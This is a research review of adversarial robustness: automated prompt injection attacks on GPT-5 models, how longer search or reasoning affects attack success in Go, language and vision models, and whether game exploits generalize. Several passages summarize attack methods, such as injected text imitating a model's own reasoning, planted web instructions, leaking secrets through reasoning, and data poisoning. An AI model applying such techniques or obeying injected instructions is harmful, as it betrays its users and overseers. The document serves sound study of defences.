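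GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios from the public prompt injection competition, it succeeded more often than the human participants had, although it had not trained on those scenarios. These results show that attacks on an unchanged model can succeed more often as attackers improve. They also weaken the forecast that human attackers will become less effective, since a person could use a similar system.

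OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call the company's most robust model so far against prompt injection, though they say robustness remains "far from solved". It is hard to tell how much of the improvement would hold against an attacker that OpenAI did not train. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as vulnerable as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks without becoming much harder for other attackers to break, but different scenarios or safeguards could also explain the result.

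## Whether more computation at answering time buys robustness

Adversarial training uses compute before an attack begins, but a system can also use extra compute during the attack, by searching further before each move or reasoning longer before each answer. This doesn't require knowing the attack in advance, and it usually improves ordinary performance too. Longer search or reasoning often makes attacks less successful, but the benefit varies widely from one attack to another.

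### How checking can work, and how it can fail

Further computation can reveal errors in a network's first judgment. KataGo may rate a group of stones as safe, but if its search follows the moves that lead to the group's capture, it reaches positions where the loss is obvious. A language model that reasons before answering may identify that an instruction came from a web page and not from its user.

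However, the same network that made the mistake also guides the search. KataGo spends most of its visits on moves that the network already rates highly, so it may never explore the moves that would expose the danger. The search also has to reach a position where the network's evaluation reflects the threat, which in the cyclic attack is often only one move before the capture. The number of visits needed grows quickly with depth. If a search considered three moves in every position, looking d moves ahead would take about 3^d positions, so ten times as many visits would extend it by only about two moves.

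Longer reasoning can also bring back a mistake. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested language models whose training data an attacker had poisoned. When the attacker planted a mistaken concept, raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens cut the attack's success by 12%, but the faulty reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens or more. Planted advertisements appeared about 80% of the time regardless of the limit.

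### Win rates as KataGo searches longer

Wang and colleagues tested the original cyclic adversary, which used 600 visits per move, against KataGo with up to ten million.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's odds of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 36 to 1 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 4.6 to 1 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 2.6 to 1 |

Between 4,096 and ten million visits, search grows about 2,400-fold and the adversary's odds of winning fall about 14-fold, or by a factor of 2.2 for each tenfold increase in search. With only 50 games at ten million visits, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 58% to 84%, so the total reduction in odds could be from 7-fold to 27-fold. The drop from 82% to 72% could easily be due to chance.

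If the trend continued, cutting the adversary's win rate to 5% would take about 100,000 times as much search as ten million visits per move. Ten million visits already take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so each move would take more than a decade.

The adversary gains nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, which suggests that it doesn't win by calculating further ahead than KataGo. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also beat KataGo and Leela Zero without computer help when each used 100,000 visits.

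Extra search by KataGo affects later adversaries very differently. The table combines results from Wang et al. and Tseng et al. The last column gives the factor by which the adversary's odds of winning fall for each tenfold increase in KataGo's search.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Fall in odds per tenfold search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, against 2022 KataGo | 4,096 to 10 million | 97% to 72% | 2.2 |
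| Retrained, against May 2023 KataGo | 4,096 to 100,000 | 47% to 17.5% | 2.8 |
| Retrained, against December 2023 KataGo | 4,096 to 65,536 | 65% to 27% | 3.8 |
| Retrained, against May 2024 KataGo | 4,096 to 65,536 | 75% to 56% | 2.0 |
| Ninth adversary, against its victim | 4,096 to 65,536 | 59% to 42% | 1.8 |
| Fresh adversary, against the same victim | 512 to 4,096 | 81% to 4% | About 170 |

Search almost completely stops the fresh adversary but does little against the ninth one, although both use cyclic attacks against the same version of KataGo. The fresh adversary wins by getting KataGo to fill its own group's last liberty, a blunder the opponent can punish immediately. A short search should reveal that blunder, whereas other cyclic attacks develop over many moves, which may explain the difference.

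Tseng and colleagues propose a baseline for judging these curves. They give KataGo more search against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed, and measure how quickly its results improve. KataGo needs a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its copy. By this standard, none of the defended versions is good at correcting its mistakes with more search, although they do fairly well against the fresh adversary and the gift attack.

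### OpenAI's experiments with longer reasoning

The most optimistic results for language models come from Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, by asking for more reasoning effort. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

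Many of the tasks were artificial so that success would be easy to judge. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. In another task, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word.

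One attack filled the marked block with examples of the wrong behavior, and another had a language model revise its attack up to 25 times. A third used the target model's parameters to optimize strings of numbers that replaced words, which an ordinary user of a hosted model couldn't do.

On the mathematics tasks, for any fixed number of examples, the success rate of the example-based attack fell toward zero as reasoning increased. The planted web instructions also stopped working in most settings. In some cases attacks became more successful at first, probably because a model needs some reasoning to carry out an instruction such as multiplying by 7. Longer reasoning helped against the optimized numbers on nearly all tasks, but an attacker who could insert enough of them still often succeeded.

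On harmful requests, longer reasoning improved the models' scores against 35 published jailbreaks. But when another language model could freely rewrite each request, it needed only a few attempts to find a version that worked, at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this failure to ambiguous rules. The rewritten requests often had no obvious harmful purpose, and answering them may not have violated OpenAI's policies even though the automatic grader counted the answers as harmful. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't repair a badly written one. This may well explain many cases, but attackers can also exploit ambiguous rules in deployed chatbots.

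Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. By both measures, going from the lowest level to the highest roughly halved the attackers' success rate, a much smaller benefit than on the artificial tasks. Each level's average number of attempts is based on only 20 successful prompts.

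An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini easier to attack by making it reason less, though it worked less well on o1-preview. But at all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

### Replications with open models

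Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tried the same idea with 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the amount of reasoning directly, making a model answer when it reached the limit and prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80% over the same range. Longer reasoning made little difference to how any of the models handled harmful requests, as in OpenAI's study.

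The prompts told the models not to follow other instructions, and the injected instructions were simple ones that nobody had optimized against these models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule, but it doesn't show how well the model would withstand a determined attacker.

#### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Those results are based only on the final answer. Some companies hide their models' reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. Wu and colleagues therefore also counted a failure whenever unsafe material appeared in the reasoning. By that measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000.

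They explain the decline by the same arithmetic that makes repeated attacks succeed. If every token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something unsafe, the chance of at least one such token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Some of the decline therefore comes from the measure itself, since adding text can't remove a secret that the model has already written.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in the reasoning has leaked, and harmful instructions may be as useful to an attacker there as in the answer. But a model may mention an injected instruction only to reject it, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is less worrying.

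Some risks remain even when the reasoning is hidden. When the researchers simulated a model that could call outside tools while reasoning, its resistance to injected tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. In a separate public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

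#### Attackers who adapt

Reasoning protected models less against human attackers who could revise their prompts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 prompt injection competition, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning had a negligible effect on o3-mini. Attackers often inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning, as though the model had already approved the request. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested attacks designed for reasoning models on OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and two of them succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

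The type of attack may explain why findings conflict. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) cites one study in which turning reasoning off consistently made reasoning models safer, and another in which attacks succeeded slightly less often on DeepSeek-R1 than on its non-reasoning counterpart (34.9% versus 39.1%). The paper suggests that studies reporting harm from reasoning often use attacks aimed at the reasoning, while those reporting a benefit use general attacks.

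The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) measured the share of the reasoning that concerned safety. On one set of jailbreaks, it was 27.9% when the model refused and 15.7% when the jailbreak worked. The share also fell as attacks became more complex. This does not prove that reasoning about safety caused the refusals, because a model that is about to refuse will naturally write more about its reasons for refusing.

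Reasoning also failed to help models detect attacks. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested did better with reasoning turned off. But the tests limited reasoning to at most 1,024 tokens or used the "low" setting, so they provide little evidence about longer reasoning.

### When reasoning helps with attacked pictures

Longer reasoning helped OpenAI's models less when the attack was in a picture. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the model mislabeled 46% of them, and still mislabeled 39% with the most reasoning tested.

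McDonald and colleagues propose that extra compute at answering time helps more when the elements of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. To follow an instruction to resist an attack, a model must still be able to interpret the attacked picture. Adversarial training makes that possible, and the model can then reason from that interpretation. They therefore expect models that are already robust to gain the most from extra compute.

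In one of their examples, an ordinary model described an altered picture of an American coot, a water bird, as a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelling the picture from this description alone, chose "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. With a description from a thoroughly hardened model, it chose the wrong bird at low effort and the right one at high effort.

#### A test with an attacker who sees everything

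The main experiments compared three related vision-language models: an ordinary one, one whose vision component had received light adversarial training, and the thoroughly hardened model from *Double Visual Defense*. The attacker had full access to each model and altered a picture to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for a ball. The defender added the correct description to the prompt, told the model to trust it over the picture, and repeated the description up to five times as a crude way to use more compute.

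The table gives the average number of optimization steps that the attack needed, over 12 combinations of picture and question.

| Model | Limit on changes | No description | Description given once | Repeated five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Lightly hardened | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Thoroughly hardened | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| Ordinary | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
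| Lightly hardened | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

At the smaller limit, the attack failed against the thoroughly hardened model within the 100 steps allowed. The results fit the hypothesis, because the thoroughly hardened model gained most and the lightly hardened one gained more when the changes were closer to those in its training. But most of the benefit came from giving the description once. Repeating it, which is the part that tests extra compute, added much less. The prompt also contained the correct answer, which a real defender would not know, so it is a poor substitute for reasoning.

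#### Tests with actual reasoning

McDonald and colleagues also asked the models to reason before labeling the Attack-Bard pictures. These pictures were fixed, so the attacker could not respond.

| Model | Unaltered pictures, without and with reasoning | Attacked pictures, without and with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| Lightly hardened | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
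| Thoroughly hardened | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |

Only the hardened models had statistically significant gains on attacked pictures, of 9.5 and 11 points. But the ordinary model gained 6.5 points, and with 200 pictures it is hard to tell these gains apart. Before reasoning, the thoroughly hardened model was equally accurate on attacked and unattacked pictures, so the attacks had no measurable effect on it. Its gain therefore reflects better average-case performance that carries over to attacked pictures, and does not show that reasoning undid an attack.

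Being larger did not make up for a lack of hardening. On a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible labels, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked pictures by half a percentage point for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters and by five points for a Qwen model with 72 billion. Neither gain was statistically significant by the team's standard.

The closest test of long reasoning used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason. Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped it substantially on attacked pictures only after the team had adversarially trained its vision component. Some versions whose training emphasized attacked pictures most started out more robust but gained little from reasoning. The team suggests that training had already provided most of the robustness that reasoning could add.

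### Comparing the three domains

The table gives the factor by which the attacker's odds of success fall for each tenfold increase in compute at answering time. A factor of 2 would cut a 50% success rate to 33%, or a 1% rate to about 0.5%. Compute is measured by visits in Go, by the limit on reasoning tokens for language models, and by the limit on reply length for pictures, which was raised from 5 to 500 tokens.

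| Test | Fall in odds per tenfold compute | Did the attacker train or adapt against the system? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go, strongest adversaries | 1.8 to 3.8 | Yes, but usually with less search than in the final tests |
| Go, fresh adversary | About 170 | Yes |
| Prompt injection, QwQ-32B | 2.2 | No |
| Extracting a secret, QwQ-32B | 1.6 | No |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3-8B | About 1 (no change) | No |
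| Attacked pictures, thoroughly hardened model | 1.3 | No |
| Attacked pictures, ordinary model | 1.1 | No |

The similar rates for Go and prompt injection are probably a coincidence, because the tests have little in common. Zaremba and colleagues used attackers that adapted to longer reasoning, but they reported the results for human attackers by effort level rather than compute, so a rate per tenfold increase in compute can't be calculated from them.

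The Go results come from the strongest attackers in the table, but the results may still understate what an attacker could do. The original adversary trained against opponents using at most 131,072 visits, so at ten million visits it faced 76 times as much search as in training. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version trained against at most 1,024 visits and still won 56% of games at 65,536. An adversary trained against deeper search might win more often, but the training would take a lot of compute.

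One way longer search helps the defender is by increasing the compute needed to train an adversary. An adversary has to play many training games, and each takes more compute when the victim searches longer. When Tseng and colleagues quadrupled the victim's search to 1,024 visits, a new adversary needed slightly more than four times as much compute to learn to exploit it. An attacker who reuses a finished adversary, or copies its strategy by hand, doesn't need this training compute.

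Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning makes every answer from a language model more expensive for the defender. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a company whose model reasons ten times as long about every request spends nearly all the additional compute on harmless ones. The company could save money by reserving long reasoning for risky actions, such as sending a payment, but it would first need to recognize them. An attacker who can provoke unproductive reasoning can also raise the company's costs, even when the attack fails.

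## Whether a shared trend shows that game exploits generalize

Extra search makes KataGo harder to beat and extra reasoning makes some language models harder to attack, but neither reliably stops an attacker who adapts. Parallels like this suggest that the exploits found in Go are part of a more general weakness. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and they take their success as a sign that "a broad swathe of other systems will be vulnerable". Tseng and colleagues list Go programs, image classifiers and language models as systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs.

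### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Go programs far above human level lose to adversaries that used a fraction of their training compute, and neither stronger play nor targeted defenses have ended this.
2. Image classifiers become more robust with more compute, but only slowly.
3. Larger language models are not reliably more robust without safety training, and at a given model size attackers gain more from added compute than defenders do.
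4. In three very different domains, then, ability has grown faster than robustness.
5. When very different systems show the same trend, they probably share a cause, and the likeliest one is that all of them learned their behavior from data.
6. Exploits like those in Go are therefore a general property of learned systems, and capable systems that nobody has attacked yet probably have them too.

The first three premises summarize experiments. The rest of the argument depends on whether the three trends are the same, whether they have a common cause, and what "general" means.

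### Four meanings of "generalize"

The claim that Go exploits generalize could mean that other learned systems also have exploits, that these exploits are easy to find, that they remain after attempts to remove them, or that an exploit found in one system works on others.

Exploits exist in all three domains, but this was nearly certain before anyone looked. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo had to have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that, by the strict measure of exploitability, a strong chess program that loses to one line of play scores no better than a program that always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit.

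The evidence on the resources an attack requires is mixed. Most of the successful attacks on KataGo took between 5% and 26% of the victim's training compute, a small share but still more than a thousand GPU-days. A few gradient steps per image can fool an ordinary image classifier. For leading language models, FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of a universal jailbreak range from $58 to more than $14,000. This difference of over 240 times between models of the same kind is hard to reconcile with a general claim that exploits require few resources.

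The claim that exploits survive defenses has better support. New adversaries beat every defended version of KataGo. Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defenses for image classifiers, and Nasr and colleagues got past 12 for language models. But some defenses partly worked. The best robust classifier withstands the standard attacks on about 75% of CIFAR-10 images, and nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo much harder for new adversaries to beat when it searched deeply.

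Exploits transfer between systems within each domain. The cyclic adversary won a few percent of its games against two other Go programs, and people using the same strategy did far better. Images altered to fool Google's Bard also misled an OpenAI model 46% of the time, and attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other language models. None of these exploits has crossed between domains, and it is hard to see how one could, since a ring of stones has no counterpart in an email. The attacker's general method of searching for inputs on which a particular system fails does carry over.

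### Comparing the three trends

The table divides language models into classifiers and chat models, because researchers tested them in different ways.

| Domain | What grew | What the attacker could do | Measure | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | Search before each move, and KataGo's total training | Play legal moves against a frozen program and consult its network at will | Adversary's win rate, and the compute used to train it | Win rate usually falls slowly with search; attack compute stayed near a tenth of the victim's |
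| Image classifiers | Network size, data and adversarial training | See every parameter and change each color value by up to 8/255 | Robust accuracy | Rises slowly; in Debenedetti and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute multiplies it by 1.02 |
| Language models as classifiers | Model size and adversarial training | Use the model's gradients to choose a short added string | Attack success rate, and the compute needed to reach a set rate | Howe and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size alone, and attackers gained more from compute than adversarial training did |
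| Chat models | General ability | Write and revise prompts | Attack success rate | Panfilov and colleagues found that it falls as the target becomes more able than the attacker; it also varies widely between developers |

A different quantity grew in each case. Neither Go team trained a series of programs that differed only in size and attacked each one afresh, so the Go results don't show a scaling law as the image results do. The trends also differ in direction. Robustness improves with compute in image classifiers and with ability in Panfilov and colleagues' tests, but size alone gives inconsistent results in language classifiers. Howe and colleagues, who review several of these domains, say earlier scaling results "tell an uncertain story".

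The premise that ability has grown faster than robustness also requires a common scale for the two, and none exists. Between 2017 and 2023, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 27 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy, already above 90%, could not have risen nearly as much. Robustness therefore improved faster in percentage points, but comparing the remaining errors could support the opposite conclusion.

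#### Whether the measures track one quantity

Win rate, robust accuracy and attack success rate all measure how often an attacker succeeds or fails, but the same percentage means something different in each. Two equal Go players would each win 50% of their games, so a 50% win rate is evidence of an exploit only if the adversary is otherwise weak. With ten classes, a classifier that labels 50% of attacked pictures correctly is right five times as often as random guessing would be. What a 50% jailbreak success rate means depends on which requests the researchers chose and how strictly they judged the answers.

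Even within one domain, the measures do not seem to measure the same property. DeepSeek-V3 resisted jailbreak templates better than Llama 3.1 70B but was much more vulnerable in conversation, and the ranking of Claude models changed from one prompt injection test to another. Because two attacks can rank the same language models differently, there is little reason to assume a Go program's win rate and a classifier's robust accuracy measure the same property.

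A more direct test would attack one system in two ways. Researchers could take a model that accepts both images and text, harden it against altered images, and check whether it also became harder to jailbreak with text. The hardened models from *Double Visual Defense* would be suitable.

#### Whether the trends have a common cause

The same cause could produce exploits in all three domains. Training rewards good average performance on a certain range of inputs, but an attacker can search outside that range. This explains why exploits exist, but it does not predict how much effort they take to find or how that effort changes with scale.

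The more specific explanations for adversarial vulnerability are the combined effect of many tiny input changes in image classifiers, uneven safety training in language models, and self-play in Go. Image classifiers do not learn by self-play, and neither do language models in pretraining. If Tseng and colleagues are right to suspect self-play, their results are better evidence about other systems trained that way than about learned systems in general.

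Adversarial training has had a similar effect in Go, vision and language models. Systems learned to resist the attacks they trained on but often failed against new ones. This similarity across very different systems is the best evidence that their weaknesses have a common cause.

However, training against one attack sometimes protects against another. Howe and colleagues' classifiers gained little protection against GCG from training on random strings, but training on GCG made models of every size more resistant to BEAST as well. BEAST is weaker than GCG, so the failure to generalize may be limited to training on weak attacks, which would be too narrow a problem to support the argument.

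### How independent the evidence is

Agreement between three studies is more convincing if they did not share people, methods or reasons to publish.

Adam Gleave and Tom Tseng co-wrote both Go papers and Howe and colleagues' study of language classifiers. The two scaling studies of image classifiers also share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura, but none of their authors worked on the Go papers or with Howe and colleagues. Shared authorship makes it more likely that the same expectations guided the choice of systems to attack. It does not make a result wrong, and people outside Gleave and Tseng's team have reproduced the cyclic attack on several Go programs.

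The two Go papers also share an attack method and a victim. Tseng and colleagues started most of their adversaries from Wang and colleagues' original one, so it is not surprising that these adversaries kept attacking rings. They started two others from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack. One of these found the unrelated gift attack, and the other learned the ring attack on its own. The latter is fairly independent evidence that rings are a natural weakness in KataGo, but not that other kinds of system have a comparable weakness.

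Timbers and colleagues attacked their own version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose self-play method KataGo follows. In the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one participant argues that AlphaZero's approach must be intrinsically vulnerable if two teams found distinct exploits in different programs. Another questions whether the exploits were distinct. Timbers and colleagues' adversary waited until the board was almost full, then both sides passed and the scoring rules counted dead stones in its favor. This exploit does not involve rings, but it closely resembles Wang and colleagues' first attack, which also relied on passing and scoring. Because both programs learned in much the same way, the similarity supports a claim about AlphaZero-style training but is little evidence about learned systems in general.

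Researchers may also be more likely to study and publish cases where a system fails. A team whose attack does not work has less to report, and nobody knows how many unsuccessful attacks there were. Developers like to report that their own systems withstood an attack, which would partly offset this bias.

#### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Take the claim that capable learned systems generally have cheap exploits that survive simple defenses, and suppose someone starts at even odds that it is true. For each finding, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the findings are independent,

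final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Suppose an attack on a given system would succeed 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the second and third findings partly repeat the first, their ratios should be smaller, say 1.5.

| Evidence | Final odds | Probability of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One finding | 3 to 1 | 75% |
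| Three partly dependent findings | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 to 1 | 87% |
| Three independent findings | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 | 96% |

Selective publication weakens the evidence further. Suppose each team attacks three systems and publishes if at least one attack succeeds. The chance of a published success is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, if it is false. The ratio between these chances is about 1.5, down from 3 without selection, so three independent papers of this kind put the probability that the claim is true at 78% instead of 96%.

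A system that withstands an attack is evidence against the claim, but how strong that evidence is depends on how thorough the test was. With the same invented numbers, a thorough attack is seven times as likely to fail if the claim is false (70% against 10%), so a failure would cut the 87% to 49%. If the test finds only half of the exploits that a thorough attack would, the ratio is much closer to 1 and the 87% falls only to 81%.

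All these numbers, including the even odds, are made up. The example still shows that someone who counts the three domains as three independent confirmations will be overconfident.

### Differences between the domains

Apart from self-play, several differences make Go an uncertain guide to the other domains.

The attacks on KataGo relied on the victim model staying fixed. Classifiers and language models that people have downloaded stay fixed too, but a company that hosts its model can update it, watch for suspicious activity and close accounts.

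Every game of Go has a clear winner, so an adversary gets reliable feedback from each one, whereas deciding whether a jailbreak worked takes a judge that can make mistakes. This probably makes automatic attacks on language models harder to train. Prompt injection is closer to Go when success means the model took one specified action, which is easy to check.

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is defined by a fixed limit on pixel changes. The attacker starts with a picture that the network labels correctly and makes changes that should not affect the label. The Go adversary instead uses legal moves to reach a real position that KataGo misjudges.

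*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) also tests Go programs with the kind of attack used on image classifiers, adding two meaningless moves to a position to make a program play badly. This worked more than 90% of the time on networks without search and more than 58% of the time with 50 steps of search. The result suggests that Go networks and image classifiers share a weakness to small, irrelevant changes. But Wang and colleagues call the setting unrealistic, because an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves could simply make it resign.

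Language models also differ from KataGo in that developers train them both to help users and to refuse some requests. An attacker looks for wording that makes the model help when it should refuse. KataGo is trained for only one goal, and when it loses a ring-shaped group of stones, it has misjudged the board. Better judgment might fix that error without resolving a language model's conflict between goals.

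### Whether Go was the favorable case

In reply to these objections, Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been one of the easier places to achieve robustness. If developers cannot make a system robust there, they say, more open-ended applications will probably be harder still.

A failure in a favorable domain would be especially surprising if the claim about learned systems were false, so its likelihood ratio would be larger. If the chance of such a failure were 10% instead of 30% in that case, the ratio would be 9, and Go alone would raise even odds to 90%. But Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If failure in Go were 60% likely even if the claim were false, the ratio would be 1.5, and Go would raise even odds only to 60%.

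Some features of Go and KataGo favor the attacker. A computer can easily play any number of practice games. KataGo's developers publish every stage of its training, so Wang and colleagues' adversary could practice on weak early versions. Go games are long, which gives an adversary many moves to lead its opponent into one decisive blunder.

KataGo's original developers were not trying to make it robust against adversarial attacks, so the first exploits showed only that robustness does not come automatically. The later failures are more informative because they happened despite attempts to prevent them. But Tseng and colleagues tested only three kinds of defense, and they think larger design changes may make a robust Go program possible.

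### Evidence from other games

Other games can help show whether Go is typical, because they also have fixed rules and clear winners, but programs learn to play them in different ways.

#### Card games and poker

The closest parallel to the KataGo attack comes from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI research. Its strongest program, ByteRL, won the 2022 competition by a large margin. ByteRL's developers say their version of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which would make the program unexploitable. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, trained a network to imitate ByteRL from more than 100,000 recorded matches, then trained it further to beat ByteRL. The resulting network won about 90% of its games. The attack did not use ByteRL's parameters and covered only the battle phase, with ByteRL choosing the cards.

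This is good evidence that exploits that beat strong programs are not limited to Go or to AlphaZero's method. It also casts some doubt on the hope that aiming for a Nash equilibrium will be enough to prevent them, because a method can converge to one in theory and still fall well short of it in practice.

In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) repeated the attack with almost the same result, then applied it to a new program that searches before it acts. The search samples hands and decks the opponent might have and looks for the plan that does best on average across them.

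| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate after training |
| --- | --- |
| ByteRL, without search | 90.1% |
| Rubin's program, sampling 16 possibilities | 61.9% |
| Rubin's program, sampling 64 possibilities | 69.3% |

Rubin's program was only slightly stronger than ByteRL in direct play, so two programs of nearly equal ability can differ a lot in robustness. Search made the program harder to exploit, but sampling more possibilities did not help further. Some of the attacker's remaining wins may not come from exploits, because it began as a competent player and might partly have learned to play better.

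Poker offers a clearer contrast. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling developed a test called local best response. It uses a program's own betting probabilities to work out which cards the program might hold, then chooses the best reply, assuming that nobody will bet again. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), they report that leading programs lost more to this simple attack than they would have by folding every hand.

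*DeepStack* (2017) gives results for several such programs and for a new one, DeepStack, which approximates a Nash equilibrium by recalculating its strategy at every decision. The results are in units of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

| Program | Most that the test won per hand |
| --- | --- |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4.7 big blinds |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4.0 big blinds |
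| Act1 (2016) | 3.3 big blinds |
| A player who always folds | 0.75 big blinds |
| DeepStack | Nothing; the test lost more than 0.35 |

DeepStack also beat a group of 33 poker professionals by about 0.49 big blinds per hand, when professionals consider 0.05 a sizable margin. A program can therefore be both very strong and much harder to exploit than its predecessors. The improvement came with a new way of choosing moves, which fits the view that robustness depends on how developers build a system.

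The test, local best response, looks only one decision ahead, and the *DeepStack* paper acknowledges that a more sophisticated search might find weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues found that, against a program playing at random in a simplified form of poker, local best response found only 65% of the possible winnings. Lisý and Bowling, who designed the test, also helped create DeepStack, which passed it.

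Firmer evidence comes from limit hold'em, a smaller form of poker with fixed bet sizes, which a program called Cepheus has essentially solved. The game has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, just few enough for researchers to calculate how much a perfect opponent could win against Cepheus. The result shows that a game program can be almost unexploitable, but Cepheus computed its strategy without a neural network, so it doesn't show that a large learned network can be.

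#### Stratego and Generals.io

Programs for two other games have withstood people who were looking for weaknesses. Stratego is a board wargame in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) matched their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player ever. They told him that the program would not adapt, paid him $100 for each win and spread 20 games over three weeks to give him time to prepare. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

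Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players command armies on a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) left an unchanging program on the public ladder for two months, and it ranked first in all ten weekly standings. The strongest human won 67 of 256 games against it (26%), whereas people using the cyclic attack beat Go programs almost every time.

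Ataraxos and the Generals.io program both learned by self-play, so these results suggest that self-play does not always leave weaknesses that a person can find. But doing well against people is weak evidence that a program can withstand a trained adversary. Go enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before their automated search found them. Sokota and colleagues also noticed during development that their program often became easy to exploit if they reduced the randomness of its play too quickly. A self-play program's resistance to exploitation may therefore depend on details of its training.

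#### Chess

Chess should be the best comparison with Go, since players in both games see the whole board and the strongest programs learn in similar ways. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program, on pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as a board without pawns and its mirror image. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions. A search that gradually modified positions to widen the difference found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. When Leela searched eight times as much, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

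As in Go, a superhuman chess program sometimes makes errors that a person can verify. Here too, an attacker finds the errors faster than by chance, and more search reduces but does not eliminate them. Some of the errors matter in real games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that would have let the opponent force checkmate. But the study tested only single positions. To win games this way, an opponent would have to steer Leela into such a position from the start of the game, which the study did not attempt.

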